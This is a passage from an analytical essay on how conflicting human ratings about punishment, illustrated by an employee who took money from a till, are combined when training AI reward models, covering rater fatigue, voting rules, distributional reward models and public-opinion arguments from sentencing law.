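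The researchers would have to screen about 280 people to find 94 in the harshest third and 94 in the mildest. The two groups would supply 3,760 labels in total. If each comparison costs between one and ten dollars, as Lambert's estimate suggests, the labels would cost roughly 4,000 to 38,000 dollars. An AI company or many universities could easily afford this.

Asking each rater to label more pairs would not help much. With a correlation of 0.2, the experiment needs at least 78 raters per group even if each labels thousands of pairs. If each labeled only five, 140 raters per group would be enough, and each group would supply about 700 labels instead of 1,860.

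The correlation of 0.2 and the 10-point gap are both assumptions, and a small pilot study would give better estimates of them. The correlation could be too low. When Davani and colleagues studied ratings of offensive comments, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation. If the correlation for punishment were 0.4, each group would need about 168 raters. If the correlation were 0.2 but the groups chose the harsher answer 52% and 48% of the time, each group would need about 590.

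These numbers apply only to the difference in labels. Training a good reward model may take many more labels, since InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. If two reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 labels each turned out alike, it could be because neither had learned much.

Retraining the same models from a different random start wouldn't fully solve the problem of unusual raters either, because a few such raters could still influence every model. This may have happened with the seven models in Ali and colleagues' study. The researchers should also train several models per group, each on a different random selection of that group's raters.

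### Tired raters and harsh raters

Even in a large experiment, researchers could mistake a rater's fatigue or mood for her attitude. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit training data for this problem, though they haven't yet tested it. They distinguish a rater's lasting traits from her state, which includes her mood, her attention and how well she is coping. Working conditions can change that state for weeks. If the change affects which answers she prefers, her labels partly reflect how she was feeling.

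Imagine two groups of raters with identical views on theft. When they are fresh, both pick the harsher answer 45% of the time, and when they are worn out, both pick it 60% of the time. The first group works short shifts and is always fresh. The second works long shifts and is worn out for two-thirds of its labels, so its overall figure is

1/3 × 45% + 2/3 × 60% = 55%.

This is exactly the gap that the experiment would be looking for, and it has nothing to do with how punitive anyone is.

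More labels would not remove the error. Raters' passing moods should mostly cancel out, as careless mistakes do, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this doesn't happen if the same state is common for a long time and pushes labels in one direction. Checking the data for disagreement might not reveal the error either, because raters who are all exhausted may agree closely.

Nobody knows whether tired raters choose harsher answers. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen violent or abusive material, not from people who compare chatbots' answers, although some workers may do both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose intense emotional validation in a model's answers as the main sign of strain to look for, but this has no obvious connection to punishment.

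There are still reasons to suspect an effect. In the psychology experiments that Tak and colleagues used for comparison, people who were already angry about something else punished more. A tired rater may also prefer the quicker read, and "dismiss her and call the police" is shorter than a plan for repayment and supervision. The rater would then look punitive, unless the researchers had made the two answers equally long. Fatigue could just as well make raters more lenient, if they stop caring about the theft.

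Existing datasets are of limited use for telling whether raters made a model harsh or lenient. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets often record when a rater gave a label and sometimes who she was, but rarely her workload, her breaks or what she had been reading beforehand.

A new experiment could collect this information fairly easily. Researchers could measure punitiveness on a separate day, so that a rater's mood doesn't affect both the measurement and the labels. They could assign shifts at random within each group, ask raters how tired or upset they are, and show them a few pairs twice, once early and once late in a session. If the same rater prefers a warning for the employee at nine in the morning and a call to the police at five in the afternoon, her attitude probably hasn't changed. A company that found this pattern should shorten its shifts rather than replace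 its raters, because new raters on the same schedule would soon be just as tired.

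## How should conflicting labels about punishment be combined?

No way of combining conflicting labels about punishment is neutral. A developer whose raters disagree about the 17-year-old needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning many people's labels into one training signal. With the same labels, one reasonable rule can lead to harsh advice and another to mild advice. Most developers use a rule that suits raters who want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but raters who differ about punishment want different things.

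### How 60% becomes 98%

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns raters' choices into a score, or reward, for each answer. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of Answer A and Answer B, the probability that a rater prefers B is

e^(r_B) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer Answer B (repayment, a warning and a supervised return) and 40% prefer Answer A (dismissal and a police report). The formula gives those percentages when the gap between the rewards is

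r_B − r_A = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

At this stage the reward model still holds the whole disagreement, because anyone can turn 0.41 back into 60% and 40%. Reinforcement learning changes that. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same formula as the calculation for the proposed experiment on raters, in which ideal training multiplies the original model's odds of giving B by

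e^(0.41 ÷ β).

β is the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1 and the original model gave each answer half the time, the odds of B rise to about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives B about 98% of the time.

The modest majority becomes near-unanimity because training aims for the highest average reward, and a model gets that by always giving the answer with the higher reward, however small its lead. Only the penalty holds it back. With a weight of 1, the model gives B 60% of the time, just like the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 rise to the tenth power. These are the percentages of B for two majorities, again from even starting odds:

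| Penalty weight | 51% of raters prefer B | 60% of raters prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 100 |

A weight of 1 doesn't guarantee a match, because the starting odds are rarely even. If the original model recommended dismissal nine times in ten, a model trained with a weight of 1 would give B only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer B. Xiao and colleagues found that the original odds between two answers were often extremely lopsided in the two small models they checked, perhaps because the exact wording of a longer answer is less probable. They also show that the problem persists across a whole family of penalties. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that a weak penalty, in either of its two standard forms, tends to concentrate a model on few answers.

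Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the developers of many prominent systems also settle disagreements before training, by reducing several raters' labels for each pair of answers to a majority vote. If panels of three raters are drawn from the pool in which 60% prefer B, B wins about 65% of the majority votes. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model trained on those votes gives B 99.8% of the time.

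Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that encourages variety, so that the model gives B 60% of the time, matching the raters. Their first version made one small model write gibberish. A second version, which encourages variety only among answers that were reasonably likely under the original model, brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did.

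For punishment, though, matching the raters has a drawback, because chance would decide which four employees in ten faced dismissal and the police and which six got a warning for the same theft. Halpern and colleagues point out that such variety can be valuable in creative work, but an employee has good reason to want the same treatment as the last person who took 400 dollars. A developer who agrees with the employee might accept the 98% and worry instead about whether B was the right choice.

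### Five people, one burglar

Raters could also propose a sentence instead of choosing between two answers. Suppose five raters propose 0, 6, 12, 24 and 120 months in prison for burgling an empty house. Three common ways of combining their answers give very different results.

| Rule | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32.4 months | The person who proposed 120 months |
| Median | 12 months | The person in the middle |
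| Majority vote on prison | Prison, four to one | Everyone who wants some time in prison |

The mean is longer than four of the five proposed terms. Without the harshest person it would be 10.5 months, and if she had proposed 240 months it would be 56.4. She can raise the mean as far as she likes, but the most lenient person can't lower it in the same way, because a prison term can't be shorter than zero. Removing the most lenient person raises the mean only to 40.5. Averaging prison terms therefore tends to favour harsh raters. A scale with a maximum, like the ratings from 0 to 6 that the Texan participants gave to companies' behaviour, limits this advantage.

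The median is much harder to manipulate. It stays at 12 months whether the harshest person proposes 13 months or 50 years. But it would also stay at 12 months if the person who proposed 24 months switched to ten years, so it can miss a real shift in opinion.

The vote on prison counts the rater who wants six months on the same side as the one who wants ten years. It also doesn't set the length of the sentence. If the developer then uses a typical sentence of two years, the rater who wanted six months has helped to impose a sentence four times as long. If the raters had instead voted on whether the burglar should get more than a year, they would have said no, by three to two.

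### When majorities contradict each other

Developers can also split a judgment into parts and combine the raters' answers to each part. Courts with several judges have long known that this can reverse a verdict. Suppose three raters all accept that the employee is to blame only if she meant to steal and had no excuse:

| | She meant to steal | She had no excuse | She is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
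| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Rater 2 thinks the employee stole because her brother threatened her. Rater 3 thinks she honestly believed staff could borrow from the till. Each rater is consistent. But a developer who combines the raters' answers about intention and excuse will label the employee blameworthy, while a developer who asks for their verdicts will label her not blameworthy.

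This can easily happen in a large pool too. If 60% of raters think she meant to steal, 60% think she had no excuse, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% think both. If the opinions are unrelated and equally common, the two methods disagree when each opinion is held by between 50% and about 71% of raters.

A developer who takes a majority vote on each possible excuse separately can end up rejecting all of them, even when every rater would excuse the employee. For example, one rater might excuse her because of the threat, another because the shop owed her wages, and a third because she made an honest mistake. Two of the three raters reject each excuse, so the developer records that she had none.

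Asking raters about the parts of a rule doesn't always lead to harsher judgments. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, a single forbidden feature was enough to break a rule. If three raters had each noticed a different forbidden feature, a majority vote on each feature would have marked all three absent. Combining those results would have cleared an item that every rater considered a violation. Developers can avoid this problem by applying the rule to each person's own answers first, as the researchers did, but every rater then has to answer every question.

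If the developer combines the parts, the model learns verdicts that follow from stated reasons, which is useful when the manager asks why. Combining the verdicts instead gives a result that most raters can at least accept. For a decision as serious as calling the police, it seems better to collect both and have someone review the cases where they conflict.

### Why the other answers matter

When raters see more than two answers to a question, the winner can depend on an answer that has no chance of winning. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. A rater's punitiveness is hidden context because the reward model receives only the manager's message and the answers. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry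 model with unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others.

Suppose the raters in the burglary case compare the five proposed sentences in pairs, and each picks whichever is closer to her own. Counting ties as half a win, 12 months wins 67.5% of its comparisons, six months wins 65%, and 120 months wins 20%. This method selects the same sentence as the median, and the harshest rater has no more influence than anyone else.

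The rule works less well for the shop. Add an Answer C, which recommends dismissal without a police report, and suppose that 70% of raters rank the answers A, C, B and 30% rank them C, B, A. Then let the model produce a second version of Answer B that differs only in wording. These are the percentages of comparisons that each answer wins:

| Answer | One version of B (%) | Two versions of B (%) |
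|---|---|---|
| A: dismiss and report | 70 | 70 |
| C: dismiss only | 65 | 77 |
| B: supervised return | 15 | 27 |

Answer A wins when there is one version of B, but Answer C wins when there are two, even though no rater has changed their mind and 70% prefer A to C. Answer C gains because every rater prefers it to B, so a second version of B gives it another answer to beat. A model that phrases lenient advice in many ways could therefore end up giving different advice from one that repeats the same wording.

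The harsh raters could undo this by misreporting. If the 70% always claimed to prefer B to C, C would win only 30% of its comparisons and A would lead again. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counting gives people a reason to misreport. Most raters probably don't know enough about the training to try it, but if they did, the harshest raters would submit some of the most lenient labels.

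Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also puts A first, however many versions of B there are. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then follows another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. But 30% of raters then get the answer they like least. A Borda count tends to rank highly the answers that nobody strongly objects to, which may suit a workplace better, though critics say it favours bland answers.

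The survey also describes a correction that gives each answer less weight the more near-copies it has. To use it, a developer has to decide which answers count as near-copies. Two versions of B clearly do, but "dismiss her" and "dismiss her and call the police" may not be close in meaning even though they share some words.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simplified setting, a reward model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees which is better. This can happen because the model has to score millions of answers with one set of parameters. For example, every rater might prefer a mild answer about a child who took a chocolate bar, but the reward model could still score it lower if many other comparisons had taught it to favour answers that mention the police.

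### How strongly people feel

A preference comparison also hides how much a rater cares. Suppose the two groups in the 60/40 pool would rate their satisfaction with the answers as follows, from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who prefer B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 40% who prefer A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.40 |

If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, B wins, although A would give higher average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. In this example the ratio is 0.66 ÷ 0.40, or 1.65.

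People with weak preferences don't always choose the same way, however, and this reveals something about how strongly they feel. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, a person who is more satisfied with B by an amount d picks it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × d)),

where s measures how sharply choices follow preferences. If s is 5, the 60% who slightly prefer B pick it only 62% of the time, while the others almost always pick A. Answer B then gets just 38% of the labels, and A wins. If s is 20, B gets 53% and wins again. A company that removed inconsistent raters to clean up its data would remove mainly the lukewarm majority here, and might never learn that most people slightly preferred the warning.

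With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It does without rewards and instead looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in raters' comparisons. Ordinary RLHF does worse in theory. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, its distortion is at most the square of that figure, or about 6.4. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially as s rises.

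The exponential result depends on raters mostly comparing A and B with a third answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then learns little about how A compares with B, which is the choice that matters. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the original paper, analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the model gives before RLHF, so developers should probably have raters compare the kinds of answers that managers would actually see.

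Nash learning would also prevent the switch from A to C in the example with the two versions of B. Answer A beats every other answer in that example, regardless of how many versions of B are included, so Nash learning would always give A. It mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the rest.

It is also doubtful whether strong feelings about punishment should count for more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where strong preferences should count for more. A chatbot for college applicants learns mainly from well-off students, who find information about grants for poorer families mildly annoying, so it stops mentioning grants that matter enormously to a few applicants. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who is furious at thieves may find a police report very satisfying, but that doesn't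 seem a good reason to recommend one.

A developer who wants to measure how strongly raters feel can collect more information from each one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough in theory, under certain conditions, to infer the distribution of opinion. A single comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two groups with strong opposing views. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

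### Keeping the disagreement

Developers could instead keep the spread of raters' labels and train the reward model to predict it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much disagreement a standard reward model misses, using two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. Even after the researchers set aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively.

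Most of the disagreements were about style, such as how long an answer should be, and only a few involved moral questions. One of those few is close to the subject of punishment. A user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, and the other listed some.

The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority votes. On MultiPref, the model gave the winning response an average probability of 80% when raters disagreed and 79% when they agreed. Training on every label instead lowered these averages to 66% and 67%. Keeping all the labels, which worked best in Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment, is therefore not enough for a reward model to distinguish controversial questions from others.

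Models that act as raters also tend to hide disagreement among people. A language model judging the answers picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and in 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed. Since models now do much of the rating, a developer could lose evidence of disagreement even without taking a vote among human raters.

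A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, while the standard models scored below 0.5. The distributional models predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as the standard models did. But a detector that scores 0.62 would still miss many disputes about theft. Training it also takes several labels for each pair, so the same budget covers fewer cases.

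The developer still has to decide what to do with a disputed answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious approach. They used a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. Their data mixed labels from raters who had looked for helpful answers with labels from raters who had looked for harmless ones. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules, a standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. The cautious approach did so 13% of the time and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

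In the shop case, the same caution would favour an answer that hardly anyone hates, such as dismissal without the police. But raters can use the lowest scores differently. If lenient raters give harsh answers a 1, while harsh raters give lenient answers a 3 because they save the lowest scores for rudeness, a cautious model will lean towards leniency.

### A say for each group

A developer could also train a separate reward model for each rater or group. Halpern and colleagues explain that nobody has enough labels to train one from scratch for every person. Researchers instead find a few patterns that many people share and estimate how much of each pattern a person has. This keeps harsh and lenient views separate, but someone still has to decide which reward model trains the chatbot.

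Jury learning makes that choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a new case, and the developer decides what mix of raters should sit on the jury. Suppose harsh raters pick Answer A 70% of the time and lenient raters pick it 30% of the time. In a pool that is 80% lenient, A gets 38% of the labels. On a jury with equal numbers of each, it gets 50%. The developer can correct a lopsided pool this way without hiring more raters, and can publish the make-up of the jury. But the jurors' votes are predictions, and Lerner and colleagues' classifiers predicted their own groups' opinions poorly. A company might believe it had represented harsh raters fairly when it had only counted inaccurate predictions of their labels.

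Another possibility is to protect whichever group the model serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) names two methods that bring this aim into training, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization. The following table applies the idea to the shop, with each group's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Harsh raters (20%) | Lenient raters (80%) | Average | Worst-served group |
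|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dismiss and report | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 2 |
| B: supervised return | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 2 |
| C: dismiss only | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5 |

B has the highest average rating, but the worst-group rule selects C because neither group rates it below 5. Under C, the harsh minority is much better served, and the employee loses her job. The rule ignores group size, so it would still select C if harsh raters made up only 1% of the pool. The choice therefore depends heavily on how raters are grouped. A company that grouped its raters by punitiveness would choose C, but if it grouped them by age, it might find no badly served group and choose B.

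A minority's opinions are also expensive to learn. *Who Should We Listen to More?* treats this as a budgeting problem in which a company can pay for only so many labels and must decide whose opinions to ask for and on which comparisons. If the harsh 20% supply only 20% of the labels, the company will know least about the people the rule is supposed to protect.

### Several views, or advice that fits the user

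A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same single recommendation. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) searched the research literature for three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralist model presents the range of reasonable views, and a steerable one can take on a particular view when asked. A distributionally pluralist model gives each view in proportion to how many people hold it.

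The first seems well suited to the shop. The model could explain that many people would dismiss the employee and many others would give her a second chance, and describe each side's reasons. The manager would then know that the choice is contested. This avoids having to settle the 60/40 split, but the developer still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, such as whether to mention public shaming if 5% of raters favor it. A manager who wants a decision may also just take the first option on the list.

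Automated tests may also influence which approach developers choose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied responses to vague requests. A model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what she meant. A chatbot that sensibly asked the manager whether the employee had stolen before might lose marks for it.

A steerable chatbot could instead adapt to the manager's own views. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) illustrate the advantage in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Suppose half of all users get a satisfaction of 1 from Answer A and 0 from Answer B, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats all users the same, including a coin toss, gives an average satisfaction of 0.5. If the model's answer can depend on which half a user belongs to, every user can get a 1.

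Their method, which learns from one comparison per user, guarantees every group on a list the same limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole, even when people belong to several groups. In a test with real people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. However, the guarantee requires more data for small groups, with roughly twenty times as many raters for a group that makes up 5% of users as for the whole population. The advantage also disappears if the groups are unrelated to people's preferences. Grouping raters by party or education might not help much, since these explain so little of the variation in punitiveness.

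Unlike someone choosing coffee, a manager choosing a punishment doesn't bear the result. If the chatbot adapts to each manager, a harsh manager will hear that dismissal is right, a lenient one will hear that it is wrong, and both will be satisfied. The employee's fate will depend on who her manager is, as it would without a chatbot, but the manager will now also have a second opinion that is bound to agree. The employee's satisfaction isn't counted unless someone decides to include her view. Halpern and colleagues mention a related worry, that personalised models reinforce what users already believe, and cite calls to limit personalisation.

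### Answers that nobody offered

None of these rules can recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. If every answer offered recommends some kind of warning, even the harshest rater has to choose a warning. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens with other values. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers were written to reflect traditional values and others secular ones, or to favour security over self-expression. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models.

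People's choices varied widely in every country. Almost all of the models' answers in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Sampling the same model four times, as developers often do to produce answers for raters, added little variety. Only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

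Prompting a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" worked much better, raising the two figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers then trained models to favour each kind of value, using a model judge in place of human raters. Training on the usual answers barely changed the models, but those trained on the more varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so these figures show that the models learned the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

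Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the five countries. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, which helps researchers model individuals. Raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, and an explanation might show whether someone chose dismissal to punish the employee or to protect the employer's money.

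The dataset isn't about punishment, and asking for "diverse values" may not produce answers that differ in severity. A developer could instead ask for four answers that range from doing nothing to calling the police. The design is still useful because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can apply several aggregation rules to the same labels and see how often the winning answer changes. Ten raters are still too few to measure a close division. If a population is evenly split between two answers, ten people chosen at random will divide six to four or more unevenly about three times in four.

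## Whose views on punishment should count?

Any rule for combining labels needs a list of people whose labels count. Suppose 100 raters consider the theft from the till, and 60 prefer Answer B, the warning and supervised return. Whether this majority preference should influence the manager depends on why the company asked the raters. They could be like employees applying their employer's policy, witnesses reporting what they know, or citizens voting. Companies rarely say which role they intend.

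### Employees, witnesses or voters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto calls these roles extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, a rater answers as the model's designers would if they had time to judge every case. If the designers think a first theft deserves a second chance, a rater who picks Answer A has made a mistake, and they can overrule her. The InstructGPT team largely worked this way. It wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and treated 75% agreement with its own judgments as a rough minimum when choosing raters.

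If raters' answers are treated as evidence, designers use them to learn something they didn't know. Raters need relevant knowledge if the question is factual, such as whether a police report makes a young thief more likely to steal again. An ordinary cross-section of people will do if the designers want to learn what the community considers fair.

If a rater has authority, her answer counts because of who she is, whether or not she is likely to be right. A lone contractor doesn't have this authority, but Coyne argues that a group of raters could have it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by their choices. The company would then have to follow their reasonable decisions even when it disagreed.

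For the shop theft, each account leads to a different rating task:

| Account | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What a 60/40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits our policy? | Some raters misunderstood the policy |
| Evidence of facts | People who know about employment law or young offenders | Which answer is better informed? | Some raters are wrong |
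| Evidence of opinion | A cross-section of the community | Which answer would people here consider fair? | Opinion is divided, and the model should learn by how much |
| Authority | A random sample of the public | Which answer should the chatbot give? | B wins, if majority rule is a fair way to decide |

Taking a majority vote works well for factual questions only if raters tend to be right. If 101 raters each have a 55% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but that falls to about 16% if each rater has a 45% chance. Few of the Tasmanian jurors knew that recorded crime was falling, so on some questions about crime a bigger pool would make a wrong majority answer more likely.

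A company runs into problems when it mixes the accounts. If it recruits a random sample of the public and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, it no longer has a random sample. If it also announces that the public chose the chatbot's values, it seems to pass on responsibility for decisions it made itself. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering". Vague instructions cause a less obvious version of the problem. A rater picking the more "helpful" answer about the theft may apply company policy, her own opinion or her guess about other people's, and the reward model is trained on her choice without information about which she used.

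Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and treating each part differently. Whether an answer gets employment law right is a matter of fact, so designers should treat raters' judgments about it as evidence. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne thinks designers should use extension or authority, and he prefers authority for political controversies. What the employee deserves looks like one of these disputed questions, although someone who believes there is a true answer about desert could still treat raters' judgments as evidence of it.

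Extension has some merit even here. A company has an interest in what its product tells people, and if its designers choose the advice, nobody else can be blamed for it. Authority also poses a problem for minorities, because people accept losing a vote more readily when they expect to win others. Someone who is generally punitive might lose nearly every vote on a panel that decides only about punishment, so separating punishment from other subjects, as Coyne's approach would, could make the result harder for her to accept.

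### Should punishment follow public opinion?

Criminal lawyers have argued for decades about whether courts should punish as the public thinks fit. The best-known case for doing so comes from the American law professor Paul Robinson. His principle of "empirical desert" is that governments should find out through research what ordinary people think offenders deserve, and base the law on that.

Robinson's argument is about preventing crime. Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, explain how it is supposed to work. A conviction shames someone only if their neighbours trust the courts to convict people who deserve it. Witnesses, jurors and police officers cooperate more willingly with a system they consider just. People also defer to a law they trust when they can't see why something is illegal. A law that regularly punishes too much or too little by the community's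 standards loses these advantages. The argument therefore supports leniency wherever the public thinks sentences are too harsh.

Bowers and Robinson concede that shared intuitions about justice can be wrong. They argue that a system based on those intuitions would still give offenders what they truly deserve more often than any other workable system.

The evidence that unpopular punishment causes crime is weak. *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility* (Robinson and Holcomb, 2022) relies partly on historical examples. Americans ignored Prohibition and, according to the paper, became more willing to break other laws. In Berlin after the Second World War, illegal trading grew as the Soviet authorities punished it more harshly. But Berliners were trading for food, and hungry people would probably have traded illegally even under a law they respected. The paper also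 cites the rise in American crime during the Vietnam War, but many other changes in that period could explain the rise.

In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) tested the theory that people become more willing to break the law when they disagree with its punishments. Their seven studies found little evidence that such disagreement makes people much more willing to do so, especially after some time had passed. To the extent that compliance did fall, the law's neglect of goals such as rehabilitation mattered just as much as its neglect of desert.

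They also found that agreement is shallow, as it is between Ruth and Dale. People ranked crimes similarly but agreed only weakly on how much punishment each deserved. Robinson (2013), in *Intuitions of Justice & the Utility of Desert*, claims agreement across all demographic groups about a core of wrongdoing that includes taking things without consent. Theft from a till falls within that core. But a manager who knows that everyone ranks it between lateness and robbery still has to choose between Answer A and Answer B.

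Even if the theory were right about compliance, it might not justify the punishments. Kolber (2009), in *How to Improve Empirical Desert*, objects that it arguably exploits people's mistaken beliefs about punishment to make them obey. He urges its defenders to distinguish using popular intuitions to predict behavior from using them to justify a policy. If most of the staff would resent a colleague's return, the manager has a practical reason to hesitate about Answer B, but their resentment doesn't make the employee deserve dismissal. Predicting that resentment also depends on the views of the people who work in the shop, and a national sample of raters is weak evidence of those views.

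Others fear that public demand will push sentences up. Bennett (2014), in *Public Opinion and Democratic Control of Sentencing Policy*, describes how an honest politician can lose to a rival who offers voters a simpler, tougher message. Hough and Park, who studied the British deliberative poll on crime, note that people in many countries complain that sentencing is lenient, but the sentences they prefer are often in line with what judges impose. A government that responded to the complaint could therefore end up with sentences harsher than many of those complaining would choose.

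These worries lead some scholars to favour a limited role for public opinion. Roberts and de Keijser warn in *Democratising punishment* (2014) that more public involvement threatens principled sentencing. But Roberts doesn't want courts to ignore the public. Bennett quotes him as saying that the courts' legitimacy would suffer if sentences "diverged widely and consistently from public opinion". At a seminar described in *Trial by Public Opinion* (Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2015), Roberts distinguished direct from indirect influence. Juries that choose sentences have direct influence, while public opinion has indirect influence when a guidelines body monitors it and considers adjusting sentences that differ greatly from it.

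De Keijser argued at the same seminar that following public opinion wouldn't make the public see courts as more legitimate. If courts followed people who had studied the issues, sentences would hardly change, and the rest of the public would still think them too soft. If courts followed everyone's immediate opinions, they would conflict with another common belief. Dutch people tend to want judges to be free of public influence, even though they also tend to call sentences too lenient. The seminar's reporter replied that polls on this may combine several opinions. Someone can object to the public deciding a burglar's sentence and still welcome a body that listens to the public.

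Bennett wants to give the public more control by having juries of citizens choose sentences with a judge's guidance. He notes that judges also make mistakes, and that politicians couldn't win votes by promising toughness if they no longer set the policy. Jurors would also have to face the offender and take responsibility for her future, which might make them less punitive than people are in surveys. His main argument is that the state punishes in the name of all its citizens, so each should have an equal say. He thinks a democratic decision can deserve obedience even when it is mistaken, but accepts that someone may need to overrule it if it is grossly unjust.

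That last argument is the strongest case for public control, but it applies only weakly to the shop, because neither the manager nor the company that built the chatbot acts in the name of all citizens. The argument would matter much more if a judge asked the same chatbot what sentence to impose. Raters are also a poor substitute for Bennett's jurors, since they read a paragraph about the employee and never meet her.

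### Answers that may come from prejudice

Brown and Socia found that Americans who score higher on racial resentment tend to be more punitive. If some raters favour dismissal partly out of hostility to Black people, it seems wrong to let that affect the advice a manager gets.

The case for discounting such answers depends on why raters are consulted. If their answers are meant as evidence of what is right, Bennett holds that an opinion needn't count when prejudice, manipulation or lazy thinking best explains it. If raters have authority as members of the public, discounting is much harder to defend, because a citizen doesn't lose her vote by having bad reasons. A company could still refuse to act on certain results, for example by insisting that the chatbot give the same advice about a Black employee as about a White one, whatever the raters prefer.

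Discounting raters who score high on resentment could easily change which answer wins. Suppose these raters are 30% of the total and pick Answer A 70% of the time, while the rest pick it 45% of the time. Answer A then gets 52.5% of the labels. If the company removes the first group, Answer A's share falls to 45% and it loses. But many people in that group would presumably have chosen A even without resentment, since the other raters chose it 45% of the time. The company would have discarded their other reasons along with the prejudice.

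The correlation isn't enough to justify this, since people can score high on the resentment scale without being prejudiced. There is more direct evidence of prejudice online. In *140 Characters of Justice*, Ravid and Dror (2023) analysed thousands of tweets about four American criminal cases and found that calls for deserved punishment often came with racist or misogynist remarks. That is a good reason not to treat Twitter as representative of public opinion, but it doesn't show that people who want deserved punishment are generally prejudiced, because nobody knows whose views the site amplifies.

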